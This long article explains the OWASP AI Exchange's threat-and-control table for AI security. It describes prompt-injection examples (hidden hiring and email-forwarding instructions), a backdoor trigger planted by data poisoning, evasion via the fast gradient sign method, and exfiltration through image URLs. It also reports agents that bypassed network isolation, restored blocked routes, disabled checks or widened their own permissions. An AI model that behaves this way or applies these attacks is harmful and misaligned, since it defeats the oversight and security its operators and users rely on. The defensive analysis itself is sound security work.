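# Rob van der Veer's control framework and "periodic table" of AI security

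## What the AI Exchange is and how its periodic table is built

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to protecting AI systems against attackers, hosted by OWASP, a non-profit community for software security. A large group of authors edits it continuously, and anyone may copy the text without permission or credit. Its core is the "periodic table of AI security", a four-column table that lists each type of attack beside the countermeasures against it. The AI Exchange calls these countermeasures controls and writes their names in capitals, as in RATE LIMIT.

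Rob van der Veer, who founded the project, works in the Netherlands as Chief AI Officer of Software Improvement Group, which measures the quality of its clients' software and helps improve it. He has 34 years of experience in AI, security and privacy, according to *Bio* (2026) from EXIN, the certification body whose AI security exam he helped develop. He was lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, and co-founded OpenCRE, a catalogue that links the requirements of different security standards. Software Improvement Group's profile page, *Rob van der Veer*, also lists him as elected co-editor of prEN 18282, the draft European security standard for the EU AI Act.

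The project began in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", took its present name a year later and became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025, according to the history in OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. In *AI is just software*, the opening keynote of an OWASP conference in Lisbon, Van der Veer (2024) explained how the guide became an exchange. While working on security requirements for the AI Act at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, he found that the work needed more expertise, so he called for experts to discuss AI security in the open. In June 2024 he counted 50 experts and 150 pages. By November 2026 the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange* gave its length as 383 pages.

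In August 2026, OWASP said the Exchange's author group had more than 170 members. OWASP's list of contributors, as it stood in late November, names 83 people from 25 countries, presumably because not everyone in the group has a credited contribution. Van der Veer is lead editor and shares the leadership with Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi. OWASP credits the periodic table to the Exchange as a whole, so Van der Veer's talks are a better guide to his own views than the table is.

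### The argument that AI is software

In Lisbon, van der Veer said the slogan "AI is just software" is reassuring in one sense, because organisations already have the teams, life cycle, testing, documentation and security management system that AI needs. But he added that people have a poor record of making good software, and AI teams seem to do worse than most. In his company's benchmark of thousands of systems, most AI systems scored well below the industry average for maintainability. Automated tests made up 2% of the code in the AI systems, compared with 43% in the benchmark. He said this was because AI engineers learn to get a model working and give little thought to keeping the system running for years afterwards.

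Van der Veer therefore advises organisations to build on their existing risk management, application inventories and training programmes rather than set up a separate apparatus for AI, and then to extend the security programme with AI-specific assets, threats and controls. Many countermeasures against tampering with a model are mathematical, and he told typical security professionals to leave those to AI engineers and make sure the engineers know enough about security. The slides *AI and OWASP* (van der Veer, December 2024) mark each group of controls as conventional or AI-specific, then present the periodic table under the words "linking threats to controls".

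The slogan holds better for management than for the attacks. In the same keynote he recommended zero trust towards models, which means giving them little data and limiting what their output can trigger, because a model can be wrong with or without an attacker. He also discussed indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads. His example was a job application with a line telling the model to hire the applicant. Conventional software has injection attacks too, but there a programmer can usually separate code from data, whereas natural language has no strict division between instructions and data. Van der Veer called the problem "impossible to solve" and said that for some uses the best answer is not to use AI.

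### What the Exchange covers

The Exchange limits its scope to threats against the new assets that an AI system brings. An asset is anything worth protecting, and the new ones are the training data, the model, its input and output, and augmentation data, which is added to the input at run time and includes retrieved documents, system prompts and an agent's memory. A user database connected to the same system also needs protection, but the Exchange leaves it to existing security programmes and the many guides that already cover such assets. OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), a 321-page snapshot generated on 21 April 2026, presents the whole guide as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme.

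The guide treats controls the same way. Encrypting a training database is a conventional control, meaning an ordinary IT measure applied to an AI asset, so the guide adds only the details specific to AI. Adding noise to a training set is an AI-specific control, and the guide discusses it in full. The guide defines AI broadly, including rule-based expert systems and linear regression as well as large language models.

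An attacker, in the Exchange's scheme, wants to disclose, deceive or disrupt. These goals lead to six impacts, an impact being a kind of harm to an asset:

- Disclosure of training or test data.
- Disclosure of the model as intellectual property, which includes its parameters and the process and data behind them.
- Disclosure of input or augmentation data.
- Deception, through harm to the integrity of the model's behaviour.
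- Disruption, through harm to the model's availability.
- Harm of any of these kinds to assets that are not specific to AI.

The line between deception and disruption depends partly on intent. Under this scheme, making a model misbehave to halt normal operations harms availability, though the misbehaviour could look the same in an attempt to fool users. In OWASP's August 2025 edition, the third impact on the list covered only input data, and augmentation data was added later.

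Threats, or possible attacks, fall into three types according to when and how the attacker gets in. Development-time threats arise while engineers collect data and train or obtain a model. Input threats come through ordinary use of the running model, with the attacker supplying input and reading the output. The remaining runtime threats attack the running system by other means, such as stealing the input that other people have sent.

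Impact and route are separate questions because one harm can have several routes. An attacker can learn what is in the training data by breaking into the database, or by submitting a person's record to the finished model and studying the answer for signs that the record was in the training set. The second method is called membership inference, and encrypting the database does not prevent it. An attack may also combine several threats. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who steals a model from a development environment, experiments on the copy to find an input that misleads it, and then sends that input to the deployed system.

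### The eighteen rows

The periodic table has four columns: asset and impact, attack surface (where and when the attack enters), threat, and controls. The Exchange also shows the table without the controls column, as an overview of threats called the AI security matrix. Van der Veer showed a forerunner of the matrix on a slide in Lisbon, with 19 threats, no controls and a column describing the damage to the business.

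Four bundles of controls recur in the last column, and short labels can stand for them:

- *Limit behaviour*: controls on the harm a misbehaving model can do, such as OVERSIGHT and LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE.
- *Limit data*: DATA MINIMIZE, SHORT RETAIN and OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA.
- *Guard use*: MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT and MODEL ACCESS CONTROL.
- *Guard development*: DEV SECURITY, SEGREGATE DATA and FEDERATED LEARNING.

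Governance controls, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and assigning responsibility for them, apply to every row, so the cells leave them out. With those abbreviations, the April 2026 table is as follows:

| Asset and impact | Attack surface | Threat | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, integrity | Runtime: model use | Direct prompt injection (the user's own instructions manipulate the model) | Limit behaviour; guard use; MODEL ALIGNMENT, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING |
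| Model behaviour, integrity | Runtime: model use | Indirect prompt injection (the instructions arrive in other content) | Limit behaviour; INPUT SEGREGATION, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING |
| Model behaviour, integrity | Runtime: model use | Evasion (crafted data, not instructions, causes a wrong decision) | Limit behaviour; guard use; ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING, EVASION INPUT HANDLING, UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING, INPUT DISTORTION, EVASION ROBUST MODEL, ADVERSARIAL ROBUST DISTILLATION, TRAIN ADVERSARIAL |
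| Model behaviour, integrity | Runtime: break into deployed model | Direct runtime model poisoning (altering the running model) | Limit behaviour; RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY, RUNTIME MODEL IO INTEGRITY |
| Model behaviour, integrity | Development: engineering environment | Direct development-time model poisoning | Limit behaviour; guard development; SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE, MODEL ENSEMBLE |
| Model behaviour, integrity | Development: engineering environment | Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | Limit behaviour; guard development; SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE, MODEL ENSEMBLE; DATA QUALITY CONTROL, MORE TRAIN DATA, TRAIN DATA DISTORTION, POISON ROBUST MODEL, TRAIN ADVERSARIAL |
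| Model behaviour, integrity | Development: supply chain | Supply-chain model poisoning (obtaining a manipulated model) | Limit behaviour; guard development, by the supplier; SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE and MODEL ENSEMBLE, by the producer |
| Training data, confidentiality | Runtime: model use | Disclosure in output | Limit data; guard use; SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING |
| Training data, confidentiality | Runtime: model use | Model inversion and membership inference | Limit data; guard use; UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING, OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, SMALL MODEL |
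| Training data, confidentiality | Development: engineering environment | Direct training data leak | Limit data; guard development |
| Model, confidentiality | Runtime: model use | Model exfiltration (copying a model by harvesting its inputs and outputs) | Guard use; UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING |
| Model, confidentiality | Runtime: break into deployed model | Direct runtime model leak | RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY, MODEL OBFUSCATION |
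| Model, confidentiality | Development: engineering environment | Direct development-time model leak | Guard development |
| Model behaviour, availability | Model use | AI resource exhaustion | Guard use; DOS INPUT VALIDATION, LIMIT RESOURCES |
| Model input, confidentiality | Runtime: all IT | Input data leak | MODEL INPUT CONFIDENTIALITY |
| Any asset, any impact | Runtime: all IT | Output contains conventional injection (such as a malicious script in the model's answer) | ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT |
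| Any asset, any impact | Runtime: all IT | Generic runtime security threats | Conventional runtime security |
| Any asset, any impact | Runtime: all IT (as printed) | Generic development-environment and supply-chain threats | Conventional development security and supply chain management |

Seven of the eighteen rows concern the integrity of the model's behaviour. The last two do little more than refer the reader to conventional security, which is the scope rule at work. (The attack surface in the final row looks like a slip: the threat is a development-time one, and the Lisbon slide classed its predecessor that way.)

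### A pattern in the controls column

The entries in the last column are more regular than they look. What follows is a reading of the table; the Exchange does not state it as a formula:

*controls for a threat = governance + a set fixed by the impact + a set fixed by the attack surface + controls specific to the threat*

Model inversion, for example, calls for nine controls on top of governance. In this attack, an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model repeatedly and adjusting each query based on the last answer. Three of the controls limit data, because the attack harms the confidentiality of training data. Monitoring, rate limits and access control apply because the attacker gets in by using the model. The other three address the method itself. UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING deals with suspicious sequences of queries, OBSCURE CONFIDENCE withholds detail about how sure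 the model is, and SMALL MODEL leaves the model less room to store individual records.

Changing one term at a time tests this reading. If the attacker still wants the training data but copies it from the engineering environment, no queries are necessary, so the development controls replace both the controls on use and the three specific controls. The result is exactly the table's row for a direct training data leak. If the attacker still works through queries but wants the model itself, the controls that limit data no longer apply, nor do OBSCURE CONFIDENCE and SMALL MODEL. The remaining controls match the table's row for model exfiltration.

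Development-time data poisoning is harder to classify. Van der Veer's example was a missile whose model must tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An attacker who gains access to the image database adds pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot on them and labels these "enemy". The test images contain no red dots, so the model passes its tests. An attacker can later make the missile target a commercial aircraft just by shining a laser dot on it.

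The impact here is on the model's behaviour, so the controls that limit behaviour apply. In the keynote, these were human or automated oversight, or not letting AI control a deadly missile. The attack surface adds the set of development controls. Five more controls are specific to poisoned data, including searching the data for deviations and adding noise to it. None of these groups includes SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE or MODEL ENSEMBLE (the use of several models together), which appear in all three rows on development-time poisoning but in neither of the two rows on leaks from the engineering environment. These two controls depend on the combination of impact and attack surface, so the sum needs an extra term for that combination.

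A long list of controls doesn't guarantee protection either. Van der Veer warned that noise reduces accuracy, that natural deviations in the data hide the planted ones, and that none of the engineering controls against poisoning fully solves the problem.

The row for indirect prompt injection does not fit the pattern. It has the same impact and attack surface as direct prompt injection, yet its cell contains no monitoring, rate limit or access control. This may be partly because the attacker is not the person using the model, so restrictions on the user would not affect the attacker. That would not explain the absence of monitoring. The pattern is also weak for break-ins at run time, where the rows on poisoning and leaking a deployed model have no control in common. It works best as a memory aid for the rows on model use and development, which make up most of the table.

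### How the table has changed

The table already had eighteen rows in OWASP's August 2025 edition, but several threats have since been renamed and the controls revised. The row for direct prompt injection changed most. In 2025 its cell listed limits on behaviour, input validation and unspecified "further controls implemented in the model itself". By April 2026 the cell also listed monitoring, rate limits and access control, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING had replaced plain input validation, and the unspecified controls were identified as MODEL ALIGNMENT. The row now follows the additive pattern, which it did not in 2025.

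For evasion, the AI Exchange kept the general controls and the four that change the model or distort its input. It replaced two controls for detecting odd and adversarial input with ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING and EVASION INPUT HANDLING, and added UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING.

That last control was also added to the row once called "model theft through use", where the cell held only monitoring, rate limits and access control in August 2025. The threat was renamed "model exfiltration" between December 2025, when OWASP's *AI Security Overview* still used the old name, and the snapshot of 21 April 2026. The row for model inversion gained the same control over the period. These additions make sense as a single revision, because copying a model and reconstructing its training data both take many queries, each of which may look harmless. Evasion can too, when the attacker has to probe a model from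 outside.

The table partly resembles the periodic table in chemistry. Its rows are ordered, and threats that share an impact or an attack surface tend to share controls, somewhat as elements in one column share properties. But chemists could also use gaps in their table to predict undiscovered elements, whereas an unfilled combination here, such as model confidentiality and the supply chain, is no evidence that such an attack exists. A new threat gets a row only when the authors decide to add one. In April 2026, the guide already had sections on leaking and manipulating augmentation data, but the table had no row for either.

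## Governance and general controls: managing AI, holding less data, limiting what a model can do

Many of the controls in the periodic table's last column do not depend on the details of any one attack. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* groups them into three families. Governance controls bring an organisation's use of AI under management and apply to every row. Data limitation controls reduce the amount of data that can be stolen and apply to three rows. Limits on unwanted behaviour reduce the harm a model can do and apply to seven rows.

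### Governance

Each of the six governance controls extends something a company with a security management system usually already has. Such a system combines policies, risk analysis, training and audits in one continuing process.

| Control | What it extends | What it adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI PROGRAM | General governance and risk management | An inventory of AI systems and ideas, an impact analysis of each, and people accountable for models and data |
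| SEC PROGRAM | The security management system | Twelve kinds of AI asset, from training data to notes on experiments, and the threats to them |
| SECDEV PROGRAM | Secure software development | Code review, threat modelling and security tests for data preparation and model training |
| DEV PROGRAM | General software engineering | Versioning, documentation and automated tests for data scientists' work, and records of where data came from |
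| CHECK COMPLIANCE | Compliance management | AI laws, with each requirement traced to a risk, a control, an owner and evidence |
| SEC EDUCATE | Security training | The threats that apply to the organisation's own AI systems, taught to engineers as well as security staff |

The Exchange concedes that one could call AI PROGRAM out of scope for cybersecurity, but it comes first because nobody can protect a system they don't know about. The minimum is an inventory, followed by a risk analysis that identifies threats, controls and the people responsible. The impact analysis also covers whether the law allows the application and whether the problem needs AI at all. Answering the second question can save the most work, because removing an unnecessary AI component also removes its AI risks.

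The biggest change for an experienced security team is probably in the development environment. Conventional programmers normally avoid working with real sensitive data, but AI engineers often need it to train and test a model. A company may therefore have to install malware detection on engineers' machines, or set up decoys such as a fake data store that raises an alarm when an intruder opens it.

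Compliance is a weaker guide to what a company needs to protect. Many AI rules concern harm to individuals and society, and the Exchange points out that the EU AI Act does not cover the risk of losing company secrets. A company that relied only on the Act could overlook the theft of its own model.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security, and corresponds to the AI PROGRAM control. It does not explain how to train a model, trace its data or manage its versions. ISO/IEC 5338 covers that engineering work by extending an existing standard on the software life cycle, and corresponds to DEV PROGRAM. According to the Exchange, each standard covers its control fully. Its assessment of ISO/IEC 5338 is not independent, because van der Veer led the writing of both that standard and the Exchange.

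The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* puts the work in order with five steps, abbreviated to GUARD:

1. **Govern:** set up the AI programme, with its inventory, responsibilities and policies.
2. **Understand:** work out which threats apply, teach staff about them, and separate the organisation's own controls from those its suppliers must provide.
3. **Adapt:** add AI to existing threat modelling, testing, software development and supplier management.
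4. **Reduce:** hold less sensitive data and limit what models can do.
5. **Demonstrate:** collect evidence for management, regulators and clients that the safeguards work.

The order makes sense for a whole organisation, but parts of the fourth step can start before the third is finished. For example, an administrator can remove an assistant's permission to send email on the day the assistant is found during the inventory.

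### Holding less data

Training data can leak through a model's ordinary answers, through repeated queries or through a break-in to the engineering environment, and the table has a row for each. The controls for holding less data appear in all three rows because data the organisation never kept cannot leak in any of these ways.

DATA MINIMIZE means removing fields and records that the model can do without. Engineers can find unneeded fields by leaving each one out and checking whether the model still performs well. The Exchange notes that AI models often tolerate missing data better than conventional applications do, so engineers may be able to remove more than they expect. ALLOWED DATA means removing data that the organisation is not permitted to use for the intended purpose, such as personal data collected for another purpose from people who haven't consented to the new use. SHORT RETAIN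 means deleting or anonymising data once nobody needs it, unless another rule requires a record.

When an organization deletes a person's record from a source database, it should also delete the record from the training set. A model already trained on the record may still hold traces of it until engineers retrain the model.

OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA is for sensitive data that has to stay. The simpler methods replace names with tokens, blur exact values into broad categories or add random noise to numbers. A more elaborate one, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, works in four steps:

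1. Engineers split the sensitive data into parts that do not overlap and train a separate "teacher" model on each.
2. The teachers all answer the same new questions.
3. The engineers combine the answers, as in a vote, and add noise to the result.
4. A "student" model learns only from these noisy answers and never has access to the original data.

Each record influences only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise can hide a difference that small. Differential privacy makes this kind of protection exact. In its standard form, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results:

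*P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)*

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, the limit is a factor of 148, which is a very weak guarantee.

A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The Exchange describes this trade-off for noisy training and for heavy masking, but gives no figures for the loss, which depends on the data and the task. Removing fields that do not affect performance avoids this loss, but it may protect less, since the sensitive fields are sometimes the useful ones. MORE TRAIN DATA, which the table lists as a control against data poisoning, conflicts with holding less data because it involves collecting more.

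Obfuscation has limits even when engineers do it well. Someone who obtains the table linking tokens to names can undo the replacement, and a record without a name may still identify a person through locations, times and websites visited. This family of controls also doesn't protect equally in all three rows. Deleting a sensitive field protects its contents, but an attacker may still be able to tell that a person was in the training set. Preventing that requires removing the whole record or using something like differential privacy.

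In the Exchange's April 2026 table, the cells for these rows list three of the four controls. ALLOWED DATA is missing, perhaps because its main purpose is legal.

### Limiting what a model can do

The third family is based on the Exchange's warning, in the Reduce step of GUARD, that "AI models can always be wrong or manipulated". The idea is older than the current guide. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, from December 2023, the software developer Simon Willison advised designers to assume that an attack could succeed and to limit the damage. Van der Veer advised zero trust towards models for the same reason in his Lisbon keynote six months later.

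Limits on what a model can do have to be enforced outside the model. A developer might write "never forward email outside the company" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. But an attacker who can manipulate the model can also get it to ignore this rule, which is only more text in its input. The Exchange therefore states that "policies in system prompts are not enforceable controls". It recommends that ordinary software between the model and the mail server check each action and tell the model only whether the action is allowed.

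This also explains why the family appears in all seven rows on the integrity of model behaviour. The attacker may use instructions, misleading data, a poisoned training set or an altered model, but each produces output that the owner did not want. Limiting what that output can trigger works even if nobody knows the cause. It does not make the attack less likely, though, and it helps least when the output itself does the harm, as when a doctor relies on a wrong diagnosis.

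**LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE** is the most direct of these limits. The Exchange illustrates it with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. Suppose a developer connects the assistant through an administrator's account, and an outsider then sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to forward confidential emails to an outside address.

| The assistant can... | With an administrator's account | With the user's own rights | With rights for summarising only |
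|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read colleagues' email | Yes | No | No |
| Send or delete email | Yes, for anyone | Yes, for this user | No |

If the agent uses the administrator's account, the attacker could get email from the whole company. Limiting the agent to the user's own rights confines the attack to one mailbox, but the agent can still forward email, because the user is allowed to send it. Read-only access prevents the forwarding. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* goes further by dividing the work between two agents. One organises the work, and the other writes the summaries without access to the mail server, so an attacker who takes over the second agent controls only the text it writes.

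An attacker can still benefit from controlling what a model writes, even if the model can only read email. The Exchange lists misinformation in the summaries among the harms that read-only access should prevent. This looks like a mistake, because a manipulated model can still leave out an invoice or invent a deadline.

If the user also wants replies, the assistant can write drafts and let the user send them. This works only if the assistant cannot change a draft after the user has checked it and its own account has no permission to send.

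Tight permissions can make tasks fail, because an agent may lack a right it turns out to need. The Exchange acknowledges that this gives users an incentive not to restrict their agents. At a minimum, it recommends using separate agents for permissions that could do severe damage, such as running commands. An agent can also do harm within its permissions, or through a series of small steps that are each allowed. To prevent the latter, the Exchange recommends keeping a running total of an agent's actions over a session and blocking combinations that break a rule.

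**OVERSIGHT** means checking what a model does and stepping in. Software can do this at scale, for example by stopping an email summariser that tries to send a thousand messages. But nobody can list every unwanted behaviour in advance, and some checks react only after it has begun. People can judge unfamiliar cases better, but they are slower and more expensive. They also tire of approving requests that are nearly always harmless, and someone who has not followed a task may not know what they are approving.

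The Exchange sorts an agent's actions into four tiers before deployment. In the first, the agent may act alone. In the second, it may act after notifying a user, who can cancel the action. In the third, it may act only after a person has actively approved. In the fourth, it can't start until a person initiates the task. Software outside the agent has to enforce the tier, because a manipulated agent could otherwise skip the approval.

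**MODEL ALIGNMENT** works from inside the model, through training and instructions. It is flexible because a model can learn from many examples where a boundary lies, even when no one could write it as a rule. But it is not reliable, and the boundary may move after training. The Exchange classes it as a probabilistic control, to combine with deterministic external controls when the stakes are high.

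**CONTINUOUS VALIDATION** means repeatedly testing the model on data with known answers, especially after retraining and before release. A sudden change in the results may reveal poisoning, and the team can then return to an earlier version. The tests will probably miss a hidden trigger like the red dot in van der Veer's missile example, and they are a poor defence against evasion. So this control is useful mainly in the rows on poisoning, although the Exchange attaches the whole family to all seven rows.

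**AI TRANSPARENCY** and **EXPLAINABILITY** are meant to keep people from trusting a model too much, without restricting the model itself. AI TRANSPARENCY involves telling users roughly how the system works, how accurate it is and which risks remain. EXPLAINABILITY involves explaining individual decisions so that users may notice errors in them. Transparency conflicts with another general control, DISCRETE, which involves keeping technical details from attackers, and the Exchange leaves each organisation to find the balance.

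### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Every row of the periodic table describes an attack, so the table has no row for a model that misbehaves on its own. The Exchange deliberately limits its threat analysis to manipulation by attackers and excludes ordinary errors and bias. This leaves out many of the risks from agents that act on their own. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), traces the dangers of agents to malicious people but also to the models, which may pursue a goal too literally or exploit a loophole instead of solving the problem. During 2026, OpenAI reported a series of incidents in which its own agents misbehaved.

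The Exchange intends its limits on model behaviour to address mistakes as well as attacks. *General controls* lists poor training data, outdated models and engineering errors among the causes of unwanted behaviour, and says that controlling it is a responsibility that goes beyond security. Some of its advice on oversight applies whatever the cause of an agent's misbehaviour. It recommends flagging agents that disable checks or widen their own permissions without approval, even when they present the change as a performance improvement. It also recommends giving operators an off switch that the agent cannot control.

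This answers the objection for the controls. An email assistant without permission to send cannot forward confidential messages, whether an attacker or its own error prompts the attempt. The objection still applies to using the table to find risks. If only trusted staff use an internal agent and it reads only trusted data, a team looking for possible attackers could rule out prompt injection and conclude that the agent needs no limits, even though it might still delete the wrong files.

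The Exchange used to guard against that conclusion more explicitly. In its December 2025 edition, the instructions for identifying risks said that unwanted model behaviour always applies, so every organisation needs governance controls and limits on model behaviour. By April 2026, those instructions no longer included that passage. A later step in the guide, on selecting controls, still says that the general controls "apply universally", but a team that works only from the table's rows would not see it.

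## Controls that protect data and models, restrict use and monitor it

Limiting a model's permissions reduces the harm a successful attack can do. Most of the other controls in the periodic table prevent attacks or detect them early, so they depend on where the attacker gets in.

### The engineering environment

An attacker who breaks into a training database can copy the data or, with write access, change it to poison the model. The table therefore lists the same controls (DEV SECURITY, SEGREGATE DATA and FEDERATED LEARNING) in all four rows on attacks in the engineering environment. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly recommends isolating training environments to protect against both supply-chain weaknesses and model theft.

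DEV SECURITY means applying ordinary security measures to training data, model parameters and technical documentation. Some measures, such as encryption, mainly prevent leaks, while others mainly detect tampering. For example, engineers can compute a hash of each approved file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, then recompute it before training and compare the two.

A hash of the dataset file is not always enough to detect changes to the data. The image dataset LAION-400M consists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can replace the image after engineers have approved the list. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* therefore advises teams to verify each entry by hash.

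SEGREGATE DATA means keeping sensitive material in separate areas, each open only to the people who need it. An application developer may need to read the training data but not change it. Engineers can also use a separate training area to test incoming data for poisoning that happened earlier, at a supplier or during preparation.

Segregation does not stop an insider who has legitimate access. CONF COMPUTE addresses part of that risk by hiding training data and parameters from the model's engineers, even during processing. The Exchange describes it in a single sentence and recommends it only where the technology is available. No row of the April 2026 table includes it.

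FEDERATED LEARNING lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. If five hospitals want to train a model on their scans, a central server sends each hospital the current model, each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns the updated version, and the server combines the five updates. A break-in at one hospital then exposes only that hospital's scans, but there are five places to break into. If each has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one hospital loses data is about 10%. A single central database with the same 2% chance would be breached less often, but the intruder would get all five hospitals' scans.

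The hospitals also have to trust the server's operator, who can reconstruct some of the scans from the updates. Minimising the data or adding noise reduces that risk.

Federated learning is a doubtful choice for the rows on poisoning. Any participant can send back a poisoned update, and the Exchange warns that the method gives attackers more ways to poison a model and can make the model easier to steal as it travels between participants and a server. The clearest benefit is in the row on leaked training data, so the shared set of controls is less uniform than it looks in the table.

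### Suppliers

SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE applies to the three rows on development-time poisoning. It extends a company's checks on purchased software to data, models, model hosting and what the Exchange calls "abilities", such as outside tools that an agent uses. It relies mainly on a record, often called an AI bill of materials, of where each item came from, who changed it and which version is in use. The Exchange notes that this record doesn't block anything by itself, so somebody has to build a check that uses it, such as a deployment process that rejects any model whose hash differs from the recorded one.

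That check would catch a file altered after the supplier released it, but not a model that the supplier had already poisoned, knowingly or not. Some model files can also run code when opened, and public model libraries have repeatedly distributed files containing malicious code. The Exchange therefore suggests inspecting models from less trusted sources before loading them, then running them in an isolated environment while watching for unexpected network traffic. These tests are better at finding malicious code than at finding a hidden trigger in the model's behaviour.

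In the row on supply-chain poisoning, the supplier, who trains the model, is responsible for the controls on the engineering environment. The producer, who builds a system with the model, is responsible for SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE and MODEL ENSEMBLE. A producer can't secure a supplier's computers, but it can ask for evidence and write security requirements into the contract.

The producer's second control, MODEL ENSEMBLE, is harder to apply. The Exchange defines it as splitting the training set at random, training a model on each part and ignoring any model whose output deviates from the others. A producer that buys a finished model usually has no training set to split. It could instead compare models from different suppliers, at extra cost, but models trained on the same poisoned public data might share the fault.

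### Poisoned training data

An ensemble works best when few training records are poisoned. Suppose engineers divide a training set into ten parts and train a model on each. A single poisoned record can affect only one model, and the other nine can outvote it. If an attacker plants 30 records, the chance that any given part contains none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so on average fewer than one of the ten models is trained on clean data. Clean models can then no longer be relied on to outvote the poisoned ones, though about three poisoned records per part may still be too few to teach a model the attacker's trigger.

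The other engineering controls act on the data or on the model's tendency to memorise it. DATA QUALITY CONTROL is meant to detect or prevent poisoned records. TRAIN DATA DISTORTION changes the data slightly in the hope of spoiling those records, and POISON ROBUST MODEL makes the model less able to recall them. MORE TRAIN DATA adds examples to outweigh them. This makes sense if an attacker has labelled ordinary houses as fighter planes, because correctly labelled houses contradict the false labels. It would probably help less against van der Veer's red dot, because ordinary pictures of aircraft contain no red dots and so do not contradict what the model learned about the dot.

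### The running system

An attacker who breaks into the live system can alter the model or copy it. RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY protects against alteration with access control, encryption and checksums on the stored parameters. RUNTIME MODEL IO INTEGRITY protects the software that carries input to the model and output from it. RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY protects against copying with access control and encryption. The table's rows for these two attacks share no control names, but the measures largely overlap.

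A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or change, can also help with both rows. It also helps against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers details of a model from its response times or power consumption. MODEL OBFUSCATION is a fallback that stores the model in a confusing form, which makes the file harder for an intruder to use. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends the same combination of encryption, obfuscation and trusted execution in its *Critical AI Security Guidelines*. This is weak independent support, because SANS collaborates with the Exchange and refers readers to it for details.

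A stolen model is valuable for more than its commercial secrets. With the parameters in hand, an attacker can calculate a misleading input directly. One well-known method, the fast gradient sign method, changes an image *x* by the amount

*p = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, l))*

Here *J* measures the model's error, θ stands for its parameters, *l* is the correct label and ε sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to adjust each pixel to increase the error. The attacker doesn't need to query the deployed system until the image is ready. Controls against theft therefore also protect against evasion. The OWASP AI Exchange includes them in its advice on attacks prepared on another model, but the table's evasion row leaves them out.

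MODEL INPUT CONFIDENTIALITY covers the prompts and files that users send. Encryption protects them in transit and in storage, but a model has to process readable data. A company that uses an outside provider therefore also depends on what the provider logs and how long it keeps those records. A court may order the provider to hand over whatever it has kept.

ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT deals with answers that other software would execute. If a model's answer contains a script, encoding makes a browser display the script as text. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* includes a related attack under the same threat, in which confidential data is hidden in the web address of an image. The user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image. An application that is supposed to show images probably also needs a restriction, such as a list of approved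 addresses.

Augmentation data needs protection against theft and tampering. Many systems store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable. Leaked embeddings can reveal the text of documents that are encrypted elsewhere. The OWASP AI Exchange cites attacks that recovered 50–70% of the words from sentence embeddings, and up to 92% of short texts exactly. Adding noise to embeddings reduces recovery but makes searches less accurate. AUGMENTATION DATA CONFIDENTIALITY therefore means protecting embeddings and their backups as strictly as the original documents.

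AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY covers tampering. In the Exchange's example, someone sends a customer support system a request that contains an invented return policy. An agent saves a summary to a memory shared with other agents, which repeat the false policy to other customers until somebody deletes it. Recording who wrote each entry helps investigators find and remove false ones. Automatic checks can't reliably tell a false entry from a legitimate update, so restricting which agents may write to the shared memory matters more.

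For agents, the Exchange adds isolation, meaning that each agent runs in a restricted environment with access only to the network services its task requires. Shared services can undermine this isolation. The Exchange cites an August 2026 report in which OpenAI described how agents under evaluation used an internal software package service to reach the internet without authorisation and to run a shared message board. The agents re-established both routes after OpenAI tried to close them.

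### Access, rate limits and monitoring

MODEL ACCESS CONTROL, RATE LIMIT and MONITOR USE apply to attacks made through the model's normal interface. Access control reduces the number of people who can query the model and links queries to identities. It does not stop a malicious authorised user or someone with a stolen password.

Rate limits slow down attacks that need many attempts. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an attack that takes 10,000 queries. At one query per minute, it lasts about a week, which may give the defenders time to notice. In general,

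*days needed = queries needed ÷ (daily limit per account × number of accounts)*

If copying a model takes 100,000 queries and each account may send 1,000 a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. The limit per account therefore provides almost no protection against an attacker with that many accounts.

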